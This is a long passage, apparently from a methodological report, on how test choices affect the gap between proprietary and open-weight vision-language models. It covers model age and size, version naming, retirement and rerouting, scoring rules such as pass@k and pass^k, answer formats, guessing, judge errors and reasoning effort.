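Most of the open-weight models in HumanSightBench are older than its best proprietary ones. Qwen3-VL-235B dates from 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out more than four months later, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

GLM-5.3-Flash allows a fairer comparison with GPT-6 Astra because its weights came out in late August, only about a week earlier. Using it instead of Kimi K2.6 nearly removes the age difference but narrows the gap by only 4 points. The remaining 19.4 points must have some other cause, and model size is one possibility. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the developer's documentation, describes it as a low-cost model with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and says that larger models with the same design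 are in progress. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-6 Astra.

The test also leaves out several open-weight models that were available by then, including Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B. Adding Kimi K3 might not have changed the gap much, since it scored 1.3 points below GLM-5.3-Flash on Humanity's Sixth Sense. The effect of adding K3.1 Pro is harder to guess. Its weights came out little more than a week before 13 November, the date on Su and colleagues' paper.

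HumanSightBench also omits some proprietary models. It has no Gemini or Claude model, although Gemini models led several of the earlier tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the paper's top model, on 17 November, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. That was four days after the paper's date.

Age also accounts for only part of the 28.4-point difference between the two OpenAI models, because they come from different product lines. OpenAI kept "Sol" as a separate line alongside "Astra", and the direct successor to GPT-5.6 Sol is GPT-6 Sol, which Su and colleagues did not test. Both models received the pictures at their original resolution, so image size does not explain the difference.

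Removing easy questions could have exaggerated the difference. Su and colleagues do not name the models they used for this step. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, the test would have fewer questions that it could answer, which would lower its score much more than GPT-6 Astra's. But GPT-6 Astra also led GPT-5.6 Sol by 23.6 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which a different team built, so most of the difference is probably real.

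| Category | Questions | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GLM-5.3-Flash (%) | Kimi K2.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 1,318 | 58.0 | 28.8 | 42.8 | 47.0 |
| Charts and shapes | 722 | 82.5 | 57.9 | 59.4 | 44.2 |
| Recognising colours, actions and states | 201 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 41.8 | 36.3 |
| Telling similar things apart | 181 | 83.4 | 46.4 | 40.9 | 32.6 |
| Orientation and mirror images | 172 | 65.1 | 33.1 | 55.2 | 44.8 |
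| Mostly counting | 164 | 31.7 | 11.6 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| Following lines and outlines | 118 | 66.9 | 29.7 | 44.1 | 32.2 |

GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by at least 20 points in every category. Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, however, comes from text questions, which make up nearly half of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead by about 6 points on the other 1,558 questions combined. In June or July, someone choosing a model to compare charts would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall scores.

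Open-weight models improve just as quickly from one version to the next. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 22.2 points higher than GLM-4.6V, and on PerceptionRubrics, Qwen3.5-397B scored 19.7 points higher than Qwen3-VL-235B. Each gain is about as large as the gap between the best proprietary and best open-weight models on HumanSightBench. A paper can therefore make the gap look twice as large if its open-weight models are one generation old, or make it disappear if its proprietary models are.

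Su and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since all of them worked or interned at ByteDance Seed, which makes Seed-Evolving. The model came third, 7.2 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which gives no obvious sign of favouritism. However, without the names of the models that screened the questions, nobody can tell whether the selection helped or hurt Seed-Evolving.

### GPT-4o as the proprietary reference

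OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and researchers were still using it to represent proprietary models nearly two years later. One practical reason is that many older papers include a GPT-4o score, which makes the model a convenient common reference. But its results are now weak evidence of what the best proprietary models can do.

*SciVideoBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 questions about 241 videos of laboratory experiments. Some questions require a calculation from values shown in the video, and others ask what would happen if a researcher changed a step. Each question has ten options, so random guessing would average 10%. Graduate students in the relevant fields, working without reference material, averaged 17.4%.

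The best open-weight model, InternVL3-78B, scored 38.8%, which is 13.9 points above GPT-4o (24.9%) but 25.5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.3%). The gap between Gemini versions was even larger. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 27.5%, 36.8 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GPT-4o's low score was partly due to prompting. When Deng and colleagues told it to reason step by step before choosing an option, its score rose to 35.0%, and its deficit against InternVL3-78B fell to 3.8 points, within the margin of error of about 4. The same instruction did not help InternVL3-78B. The questions may have favored Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led, because the researchers used that model to write them and many of the wrong options, although people checked what it wrote.

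GPT-4o's results were very different in a March 2026 test. In *VB*, Tripathi (2026) tested whether models can tell what a photograph does and does not show. Each of 100 sets starts with a photograph and a claim that it contradicts, for instance that a laundry basket is visible. Tripathi then made the claim true, either by changing its wording or by taking a second photograph of a changed scene, for instance with the basket moved into view. Models could answer that the claim was visibly true or visibly false, or decline to answer.

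VB's main score combines accuracy with measures of confidence and consistency. GPT-4o came first with 0.728, just ahead of the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.727. GPT-5 scored 0.625, and the best open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 0.505.

GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o because it declined to answer 78 of the 300 scored questions, compared with 16 for GPT-4o, and declining earns only a quarter of a point. When they did answer, GPT-5 was right 85.1% of the time and GPT-4o 83.1%, so the scores don't show that GPT-4o sees better.

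If every declined question is counted as wrong, plain accuracy is 78.7% for GPT-4o and 56.7% for Gemma 3 12B, a gap of 22 points. These figures are also hard to interpret, because two of the three scored questions in each set have the answer "visibly true", so a program that always gave that answer would score 66.7%, more than Gemma. Gemma's low score may be partly due to answering too rarely that something is visible.

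GPT-4o's place in the rankings varies just as much across the other tests that included it.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | Best open-weight (%) | Best proprietary (%) | Gap using GPT-4o (points) | Best-against-best gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from seven fields, 2025 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| SciVideoBench, October 2025 | 24.9 | 38.8 | 64.3 | −13.9 | 25.5 |
| VB, March 2026 | 78.7 | 56.7 | 78.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
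| PerceptionRubrics, 2026 | 12.6 | 61.6 | 70.1 | −49.0 | 8.5 |

When GPT-4o represents proprietary models on PerceptionRubrics, which requires long and exact descriptions of crowded images, open-weight models look 49 points better. On VB, which asks one simple question about an ordinary photograph, GPT-4o does as well as any model. An old model may therefore still be good enough for simple visual checks, but no fixed correction would turn a GPT-4o score into an estimate for current proprietary models.

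Testing any proprietary model other than the best one makes the gap look smaller than it is, or even negative. Testing an old or small open-weight model makes it look larger. When a paper does both, the errors may cancel out, but readers can't tell whether they do.

### What unequal size does to a comparison

VB's open-weight models all have only 8 to 12 billion parameters. Tripathi ran them on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model already fills the card, and Qwen3-VL-235B would need about 470 gigabytes. The proprietary models ran on their developers' servers, without this memory limit.

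SciVideoBench gives an idea of how much size matters, because Deng and colleagues tested the InternVL3 family at many sizes on the same questions.

| InternVL3 version | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | 18.5 |
| 2B | 2 | 22.9 |
| 8B | 8 | 30.5 |
| 14B | 14 | 35.7 |
| 38B | 38 | 38.3 |
| 78B | 78 | 38.5 |

Increasing model size from 8 to 78 billion parameters added 8 points, and nearly all of that gain was reached by 38 billion. On the Korean forum questions, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 10.4 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. If a large open-weight model had a similar advantage on VB, the gap would fall from 22 points to about 12 to 14. This is a rough guess because VB is a different kind of test. It suggests that size accounts for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

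Parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy across model families. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 20.3% on SciVideoBench, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model and 15.4 percentage points below InternVL3-14B. Comparing the two families at equal size would not be fair either, because they also differ in training data and design.

Small models have a particularly strong effect on averages. The 30 open-weight models in SciVideoBench average 24.3% when they answer directly, and the five proprietary models average 37.8%, a gap of 13.5 points. Nine of the 30 have 4 billion parameters or fewer. If the average includes only the four with more than 70 billion, it rises to 31.0% and the gap halves to 6.8 points. (Deng and colleagues give the averages as 38.8% and 18.1%, which do not match the individual scores they list.)

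VB's comparison is still useful to someone who owns one such graphics card and wants to know what a paid service would add, but much less so to a hospital or company that can afford a server with several.

### One name, several models

Even a paper that tests a suitable proprietary model may not specify the exact version. GPT-4o has three dated versions, called snapshots, from 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. A developer can request a snapshot by its full name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", or use the alias "gpt-4o", which OpenAI points to one of the three.

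Two papers that both report results for "GPT-4o" may have tested different models. In July 2024, the name could only have meant the May snapshot, because the August and November snapshots did not exist yet. A user's list of models in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the alias pointing to the August snapshot. The November snapshot is newer but has no alias.

None of the tests described so far scores two dated versions of GPT-4o on the same questions, so the effect of the version on visual accuracy is unknown. Even a slightly worse snapshot could have fallen behind the open-weight Qwen2-72B on the photographs from seven fields, where GPT-4o led by 1.0 point.

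The names confuse even people who follow these models closely. In February 2026, OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", an undated version based on the one in ChatGPT, from its API. The dated GPT-4o snapshots stayed, but VentureBeat's headline, *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, suggested that all of GPT-4o was going. In another post in *Deprecation notice*, a user complained that OpenAI's list of retiring models included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the snapshot behind it, so it was unclear whether the model itself would shut down.

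Some products have no fixed version. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, ByteDance's cloud division launched Seed-Evolving with a schedule of two to four releases a month. It scored 58.4% on HumanSightBench with whichever version was running at the time, and a customer who tries the model a month later will probably get a different version.

### Retirement and rerouting

OpenAI classes the models in its API as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model works until its retirement date. GPT-4o is close to the end of this process. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's model menu on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API. By then it accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic. The title of a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date.

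Once a proprietary model is shut down, outside researchers can no longer check its scores by rerunning the test. If GPT-4o is shut down in January, they won't be able to repeat the proprietary half of the SciVideoBench comparison above, though anyone with a copy of InternVL3-78B can keep running that model. New tests will also have to drop GPT-4o as a reference, which may not matter much.

Rerouting is harder to notice than a shutdown because the program keeps working with a different model instead of producing an error message. Microsoft's *Model retirements*, which covers the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, scheduled automatic upgrades for standard deployments of the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from 9 March 2026, before the snapshot's retirement on 31 March. A researcher who had not read the public schedule could have started a test on GPT-4o and finished it on another model.

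Rerouting can also affect single requests. In the benchmark table for Qwen3.8, Qwen notes that the results for Claude Fable 5 "may involve fallbacks", which presumably means another model answered some of the questions. The table does not include a count of these answers, so readers cannot tell how much the scores reflect Fable 5 itself.

### What a paper has to record

Open weights make it possible to repeat a test but do not guarantee it, because developers revise the files after release. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3-Flash* has an example. Soon after the release, the developers updated the chat template, a file that arranges the user's text and pictures into the format the model requires. They asked everyone who had downloaded it before 27 August to download it again. A user then noticed that one revision had removed support for pictures. A reply said this was a mistake and that the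 main version accepted pictures again. Anyone who tested the faulty revision might have blamed the model for errors that came from the template.

To make a comparison repeatable, a paper needs to record at least the following:

- **Proprietary models:** the full dated name, the service that ran the model, and the dates of the first and last requests. Where the service reports which version answered, the researchers should save that for every request.
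- **Open-weight models:** the exact revision of the files, the software that ran them, and any compression used to fit the model into memory.
- **Settings:** the prompt, reasoning effort, limit on answer length, and image size or number of video frames. Writing "default" is not enough, because a developer can change the default.
- **Other models involved:** the versions that wrote or screened questions and judged answers. A new version of the judge can change every score in the table.
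- **Answers:** each model's full response to every question.

VB meets much of this standard. Tripathi prints the whole prompt, gives the image resolution and the rule for repeating failed requests, and states that the released data include exact model names and dates. The main weakness is that Tripathi left the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, at each service's default without giving the value.

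HumanSightBench is harder to repeat because Su and colleagues do not name the screening models or give the judge's full instructions. They also changed the set of results while writing the paper. Their analysis of shared failures, in which all eight models missed the same 461 questions, uses the results from before a "GPT-6-Astra update". They do not say what the update replaced. It may have replaced an earlier run of GPT-6 Astra, because that model's answers already appear among the examples from the older results.

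After a company shuts down a proprietary model, its saved answers are the only part of its result that other teams can still use. They can correct a faulty reference answer, try a different judge or calculate a paired margin of error. Saved answers don't show how the model would have done on new questions, so a team that wants to compare GPT-4o with its successors on a new test has to run GPT-4o on that test before OpenAI shuts it down.

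## How does the scoring rule change the gap?

Scoring the same answers under a different rule can change the gap a great deal. *TempCloze* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked 31 models three questions about each of 1,521 videos. The best proprietary model led the best open-weight one by 20.3 points when each question counted separately, and by 35.0 points when a model earned credit for a video only by getting all three questions right. Whether models pick from a list or answer in their own words can affect the gap even more.

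### One try, any try or every try

Suppose a model answers the same question n times and is right c times. Testers can turn that record into three scores:

- pass@1 = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of n. Pass@1 is the chance that a randomly picked try is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model is right on five of six tries, its pass@1 is 83%, its pass@4 is 100% and its pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

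If each try is independent and has the same probability p of being right, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The second formula also applies when a task requires several different answers to all be right. Suppose a company uses a model to read the name, date, amount and account number on a form, and the form is useless if any of them is wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time on each item gets 0.95⁴ = 81% of forms completely right. One that is right 90% of the time gets 0.90⁴ = 66%, so a 5-point gap becomes about 16 points. If one success in four tries were enough, both models would succeed on more than 99.9% of questions, leaving almost no gap.

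For these two models, the gap grows to about 26 points at 13 checks, then shrinks because both fail most of the time. For weaker models, it starts shrinking almost at once. Two models that are right 60% and 50% of the time are 10 points apart on one check but 7 points apart on four (13% against 6%), even though the ratio of their scores rises from 1.2 to 2.1.

Real tries are rarely independent. At the other extreme, a model could be right every time on nine questions in ten and wrong every time on the tenth. All three of its scores would then be 90%, however often the testers repeated the questions. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, found something between the two extremes. They gave models three tries at each of 161 questions about laboratory images, such as gel blots and plots that sort cells by type. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right on 26.5%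 of tries. The share of questions that they got right all three times was under 17%, but independent tries would have given only about 2%. They were evidently right on many of the same questions each time. (Kimi K3, an open-weight model, tied with the proprietary Grok 4.6 for the best score on cell-sorting plots, 33.3%, though there were only 23 of those questions.)

Models can repeat mistakes just as reliably as correct answers. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four proprietary models on which way the symbols on an eye chart point. In fast mode, Gemini's answers matched across repeated runs 96% of the time but were correct only 43% of the time. Running it five times and taking the most common answer would have improved accuracy very little.

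### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google present a test of 544 questions that people find easy but models sometimes get wrong. Of these, 316 include an image. The researchers released 112 of the 544 questions and kept the rest private. In one question, the model has to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

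The questions come in families of four, an original and three variants that use the same logic. In one family, the model has to name the colours of certain letters: the second letter of each word in a sentence, the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, or the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Each model answered every question six times, so it gave 24 answers per family.

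The strictest score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four questions. It estimates the chance that a model would answer correctly on all 16 tries, four per question. One wrong answer among the 24 cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%. A second wrong answer to the same question cuts it to 7%, and a third cuts it to zero.

| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | Difference (points) |
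|---|---|---|---|
| One try (pass@1) | 97.8 | 91.2 | 6.6 |
| At least one of four tries (pass@4) | 97.9 | 94.2 | 3.7 |
| All four tries (pass^4) | 97.5 | 87.8 | 9.7 |
| At least one of 16 tries across a family | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| All 16 tries across a family | 92.4 | 63.0 | 29.4 |

Repeating the same question adds only 3 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's lead. Most of the increase comes from requiring success on four different questions. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in the family, so the questions are almost independent. Raising the two pass^4 scores to the fourth power gives 90% and 59%, close to the actual 92.4% and 63.0%. Refusals, which count as wrong, lowered Claude's score by 4.4 points under the strictest rule.

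That 29.4-point lead includes questions without images. In the category that tests vision, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 38.7 points under the same rule, compared with 9.3 in reasoning and language.

A stricter rule can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6 Luna beats Claude Opus 4.8 by 3.5 points on one try but trails it by 11.3 points when all 16 tries must be right. Luna's mistakes are spread over more questions, so it solves more questions at least once but fewer on all 16 tries.

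All 29 models, including the 11 older ones in the appendix, are proprietary and come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The results therefore show how much a scoring rule can widen the difference between models' scores, but they don't measure the gap between proprietary and open-weight models.

### Three questions about one video

*TempCloze* compares proprietary and open-weight models. A model sees the beginning and end of a video and has to choose the missing middle from four clips. Each video has three questions, which differ in their wrong clips. In the first, the wrong clips show different events from the same video. In the second, they start or end at the wrong time. In the third, they show the right event backwards, out of order or with part of it repeated. People answered 97% of individual questions correctly and got all three right for 92% of videos.

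| Comparison | Proprietary (%) | Open-weight (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, single questions | 62.2 | 32.5 | 29.7 | 1.9 |
| Averages, all three right | 33.2 | 7.1 | 26.1 | 4.6 |
| Best models, single questions | 88.6 | 68.3 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| Best models, all three right | 70.8 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 2.0 |

Changing the scoring rule increases the ratio of the proprietary average to the open-weight average from 1.9 to 4.6, but slightly reduces the gap in points.

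The ratio of the proprietary average to the open-weight average rises from 1.9 on single questions to 4.6 when all three questions about a video must be right, mostly because the stricter rule removes nearly all the credit for guessing. Thirteen of the 21 open-weight models scored within two points of 25% on single questions, the score expected from guessing, but a guesser gets all three right for only 1.6% of videos. After correction for guessing, the ratio is 5.0 on single questions and 5.7 when all three must be right, so compounding across questions explains very little of the original rise.

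Compounding does explain the wider gap between the best models, ByteDance's Seed1.8 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which both score far above chance. Multiplying together each model's accuracies on the three kinds of question predicts that Seed1.8 would get all three right for 69% of videos and Qwen for 30%, compared with actual figures of 71% and 36%. The gated score in PerceptionRubrics, which drops to zero if a description misses one essential fact, magnifies small differences similarly.

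A more lenient scoring rule had little effect on the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. Pei and colleagues gave both models up to five tries on 150 questions that many models had missed. Counting a question as solved if any try was right raised both scores by roughly 30 points.

### The same pictures in two answer formats

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report what is in a picture when something else suggests a different answer. Half of its 4,026 questions are multiple choice, and the other half are open-ended questions that the model answers with a short phrase.

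There were three conditions. In the first, the picture was odd (for example, it had an unusual colour or number of objects) and the question was neutral. In the second, the picture was ordinary but the prompt stated something false about it. In the third, the picture was odd and the prompt falsely described it as ordinary.

| Condition | GPT-5.1, multiple choice (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, multiple choice (%) | Gap (points) | GPT-5.1, open-ended (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, open-ended (%) | Gap (points) |
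|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd picture, neutral question | 77.5 | 80.5 | −3.0 | 68.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Ordinary picture, false prompt | 83.1 | 85.4 | −2.3 | 78.5 | 56.0 | 22.5 |
| Odd picture, false prompt | 77.2 | 82.5 | −5.3 | 65.6 | 63.3 | 2.3 |

On ordinary pictures paired with false prompts, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B leads GPT-5.1 by 2.3 points on multiple choice but trails it by 22.5 on open-ended questions. The margin of error is at least 4 points for multiple choice and at least 5 for open-ended questions, so chance could explain the lead but not the deficit.

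The false prompt probably matters more than the missing options. In the multiple-choice version, the true description appears next to the false one, which cues the model to check the picture. The open-ended version instructs the model to explain the scene as if the false statement were true, and a model that follows this instruction will answer wrongly even if it recognizes what is in the picture. Qwen led in both formats when the question was neutral, so removing the options does not by itself make its accuracy collapse.

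Not all open-weight models share this weakness either. The Qwen and GLM models lost 29 to 34 points without options in this condition, but InternVL3-78B lost only 6, and Gemma 3 gained 15. InternVL3 scored 65.2% on these open-ended questions, the highest of the open-weight models, which narrows the gap with GPT-5.1 to 13.3 points.

Averaged over all three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash was the best proprietary model and Qwen2.5-VL-72B the best open-weight model on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The gap between them was 6.0 points on multiple choice and 12.1 on open-ended questions. The gap on VisReason was also much wider on open-ended questions, but VisReason's two formats covered different questions.

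Wang and colleagues also propose a score that treats some wrong answers as worse than others. It combines accuracy (A) with resistance (R), the share of answers that do not repeat the misleading suggestion:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

A model with 56% accuracy scores 56% if all its mistakes repeat the suggestion, but 72% if none of them do. This score is useful for studying how easily a prompt misleads a model, but less useful to a buyer, who would get the same number of wrong answers in both cases.

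### Guessing and elimination

The correction for guessing in the first section assumes random choices, but the wording of many questions and their options contains clues to the answer. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, hid the video from Gemini 3.6 Flash in six multiple-choice video tests. The model kept about half of its usual accuracy on average. In EgoSchema, a test about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, it scored 47.6% without the video, compared with 20% for random guessing. Even a simple program that used only the wording of the question and options, with no AI model, beat chance on all six tests.

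Multiple-choice options also help a model by letting it eliminate wrong answers. Suppose a picture shows a dog on a sofa and the options are "a dog," "a bicycle," "a lighthouse" and "a violin." A model can choose correctly without reading the question, because only one option matches the picture. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Zhang, Li and Fernando, 2025) reports this problem in several widely used tests, including RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Even when the wrong options are more plausible, recognising a rare bird's name in a list is easier than recalling it.

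Piercy and colleagues also studied when the options help, by hiding them until the last step from three AI agents, systems that search a video in several steps before answering. The agents still came within 3.4 points of their normal multiple-choice scores in all 18 combinations of agent and test. The options mostly helped the agents choose an answer and made little difference to their search for evidence.

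If open-weight models depended more on such help, open-ended questions would widen the gap. The evidence for this is only indirect. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that the gap was widest on questions worded so that a model needs the picture. But the tests without the pictures covered only the six open-weight models, so the paper could not compare how much each group guessed.

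One remedy for guessing is to ask the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time. PoVisLE, the Polish test introduced in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), counts a question as correct only if the model picks the right answer in every rotation. With four options and four rotations, a model that guessed each time would get 0.4% of questions right instead of 25%.

Rotation does not remove the effect of layout, though. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, presented the same questions in 48 formats, varying details such as whether options were labeled "A." or "(a)" and whether they were separated by commas or line breaks. Changing the format moved one open-weight model, LLaVA-OV, from second-last to first of seven and raised its accuracy by nearly 50 points. Part of the cause is that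 some models' software merges a letter and its bracket into one token, so the letter the model must answer with never appears on its own.

The format also affects proprietary models' scores. On one test of small details in high-resolution images, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format, and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7%. If the two models were tested in different formats, the open-weight model's lead could be anywhere from 0.8 to 14.1 points.

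### How marking goes wrong

In a multiple-choice test, a program called an answer extractor finds the chosen letter in the model's reply. The extractor published with Q-Bench-Video, a test about video quality, accepts only a bare letter. When Piercy and colleagues ran the test without the videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 17.3% with this extractor and 50.8% when a more flexible one scored the same replies. The model had put its letter in brackets in 562 of 868 replies, and the strict extractor marked all of those wrong. If one model in a comparison writes "(B)" and another writes "B," the difference in punctuation alone could produce a gap of more than 30 points.

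Open-ended answers usually need a model judge, which can reject a correct answer because it uses different words, or accept a fluent one that misses the point. Suppose it marks a share m of right answers wrong and a share f of wrong answers right. A model with a true accuracy of p then scores

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

and the gap between two models is (1 − m − f) times its true size. If both error rates are 5%, a 10-point gap shrinks to 9, which is a small loss.

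A judge that makes more errors on one model than on the other can distort the gap more. Suppose two models both answer 60% of questions correctly, but the judge rejects 2% of one model's correct answers and 8% of the other's, perhaps because the second model tends to answer indirectly. They would score 58.8% and 55.2%, a gap of 3.6 points between equally accurate models.

Measured error rates vary widely:

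| Test | Judge | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VIALS* | GPT-5-mini | agreement with human experts on 4,685 answers | 99.9% |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | answers marked wrong that another model considered possibly right | about 3% |
| Six video tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini | difference in accuracy between the two judges on the same answers | up to 11.9 points |

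Answers in *VIALS* were easy to judge because the reference answers are short and experts had set an acceptable range where more than one answer would do. Answers about what happens in a video and why are much harder to judge. On NExT-QA, one of the six video tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 7.7 points higher than an agent called Gaia when Claude was the judge, but 1.2 points lower when GPT was. Neither judge was always stricter, so a fixed correction would not help. Running the same judge again would not help either, because repeated runs typically differed by only a few hundredths of a point.

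The 3% figure for *Humanity's First Exam* is only 0.3% of all answers, but strict scoring magnifies it. If a judge wrongly rejected 0.3% of a perfect model's answers at random, the model would get credit for all 16 tries in a family only 95% of the time. The check covered only answers marked wrong, so it did not measure how often the judge accepted a wrong answer.

Errors in the answer key can also hide real differences between models. Human reviewers working with Piercy and colleagues corrected 20.5% of the answers in LVBench, a test about long videos. Suppose two models truly answer 80% and 60% of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If a fifth of the key were wrong, the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to between 14 and 15.

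### Choosing a rule for the job

Pass@1 on open-ended questions is the closest match for someone who asks a single question and reads the reply. A multiple-choice score would probably be too optimistic, because a tourist asking what a road sign means doesn't have four possible answers to choose from.

A company that processes invoices without checking them needs to know how often the model gets a whole invoice right. Measuring this directly is better than multiplying the published accuracies for single fields, which will often predict too many failed invoices. Mistakes tend to cluster, because a blurred scan can spoil every field at once. Even so, the gap between a proprietary and an open-weight model may be much wider for whole invoices than for single fields.

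Pass^k on the same question is useful when people expect the same picture to get a correct answer every time, such as when several employees upload copies of one safety notice. It should not be the only measure of reliability, because a model can answer a test's questions correctly on every attempt and still fail on a slightly different question.

Pass@k makes sense only if something can pick out the right try. Book numbers (ISBNs) include a check digit, so a program can detect most misreadings and ask the model to try again. In the example from the first section, the proprietary model was right 64% of the time and the open-weight one 57%. With three independent tries and a perfect check, they would succeed 95% and 92% of the time, shrinking the gap from 7 points to about 3. An open-weight model that is cheap to run might then be the better choice. A question such as whether a rash looks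 infected has no such check, and three different answers may leave the user worse off than one.

Multiple choice suits work that has a fixed list of answers. For example, a warehouse that sorts photos of returned goods into "undamaged," "scratched" and "broken" should test models with those three labels, in varying order, using the prompt format it will use every day.

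## How do test settings, question selection and developers' own tables affect the gap?

Whoever runs a test decides how long each model reasons and whether it can use tools, and these choices can matter more than the difference between the models. On CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, Claude Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 4.1 points when neither model had tools and by 2.2 points when both could run code, according to the table Moonshot AI published with K3. Letting Claude alone run code would have widened its lead to 8.7 points, while letting K3 alone do so would have put K3 ahead by 2.4.

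### Reasoning effort

Kimi K3 has three levels of reasoning effort (low, high and max), and max is the default according to Moonshot AI's documentation. Other models come in two separately trained variants. Qwen3-VL, for example, has an "Instruct" variant that answers directly and a "Thinking" variant that reasons first.

More reasoning often raises scores. Wizwand's *Multimodal Understanding on MMMU-Pro Vis* collects results on a college-level test with the questions printed inside the pictures. It lists the open-weight 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL at 42.1% for the Instruct variant and 53.4% for the Thinking variant. The proprietary GPT-5 Nano scored 53.1%, which is 11 points above Instruct and about level with Thinking.

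Proprietary models also benefit from reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested models in Chinese for *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*. GPT-5 scored 91 in Thinking mode and 85 in Auto mode, which adjusts the amount of reasoning automatically. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro gained 3 points from reasoning.

*LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, June 2026) is an exception. It tests models with a sentence that has two or three possible meanings and one picture that shows which is right. For example, "A horse and a bird flying" could mean that both animals are in the air or only the bird is. The model has to choose the right meaning. The test has 700 sentences and 1,503 pictures. An image generator made all the pictures, about half of them in a cartoon style.

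Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 88.9%. At all three sizes of Qwen3-VL, the reasoning variant did worse than the plain one.

| Qwen3-VL size | Plain (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gap between Gemini and plain (points) | Gap between Gemini and reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 78.2 | 65.9 | 10.7 | 23.0 |
| 8 billion | 72.5 | 71.1 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| 32 billion | 81.9 | 78.9 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

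At the largest size, the whole loss came from one of the seven types of ambiguity, which concerns how words are grouped around "and" or "or", as in "soup or salad and bread". Accuracy on that type fell from 78.3% to 62.3%. On the other six types combined, the two variants scored within half a point of each other. The 8-billion-parameter model lost between 4 and 8 points on each of four types but gained 15 on another, and the smallest model lost accuracy on six of the seven.

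A stricter score requires the right reading for every picture that goes with a sentence. On that score, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning variant is 0.9 points ahead of the plain one, but the other two sizes still do worse with reasoning. A paper that tested only the Thinking variants, assuming they were Qwen's best, would still have overstated the gap with Gemini by 3 points at the largest size.

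Low effort seems to hurt Kimi K3's score more than GPT-6 Astra's. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* compares the two models on Artificial Analysis' general index, which is mostly not about images. From max to low effort, Astra's score drops 7 points (53 to 46) and K3's drops 14 (44 to 30), so the gap grows from 9 points to 16. Astra at low effort scores higher than K3 at max effort, and costs $0.82 per task compared with K3's $2.00.

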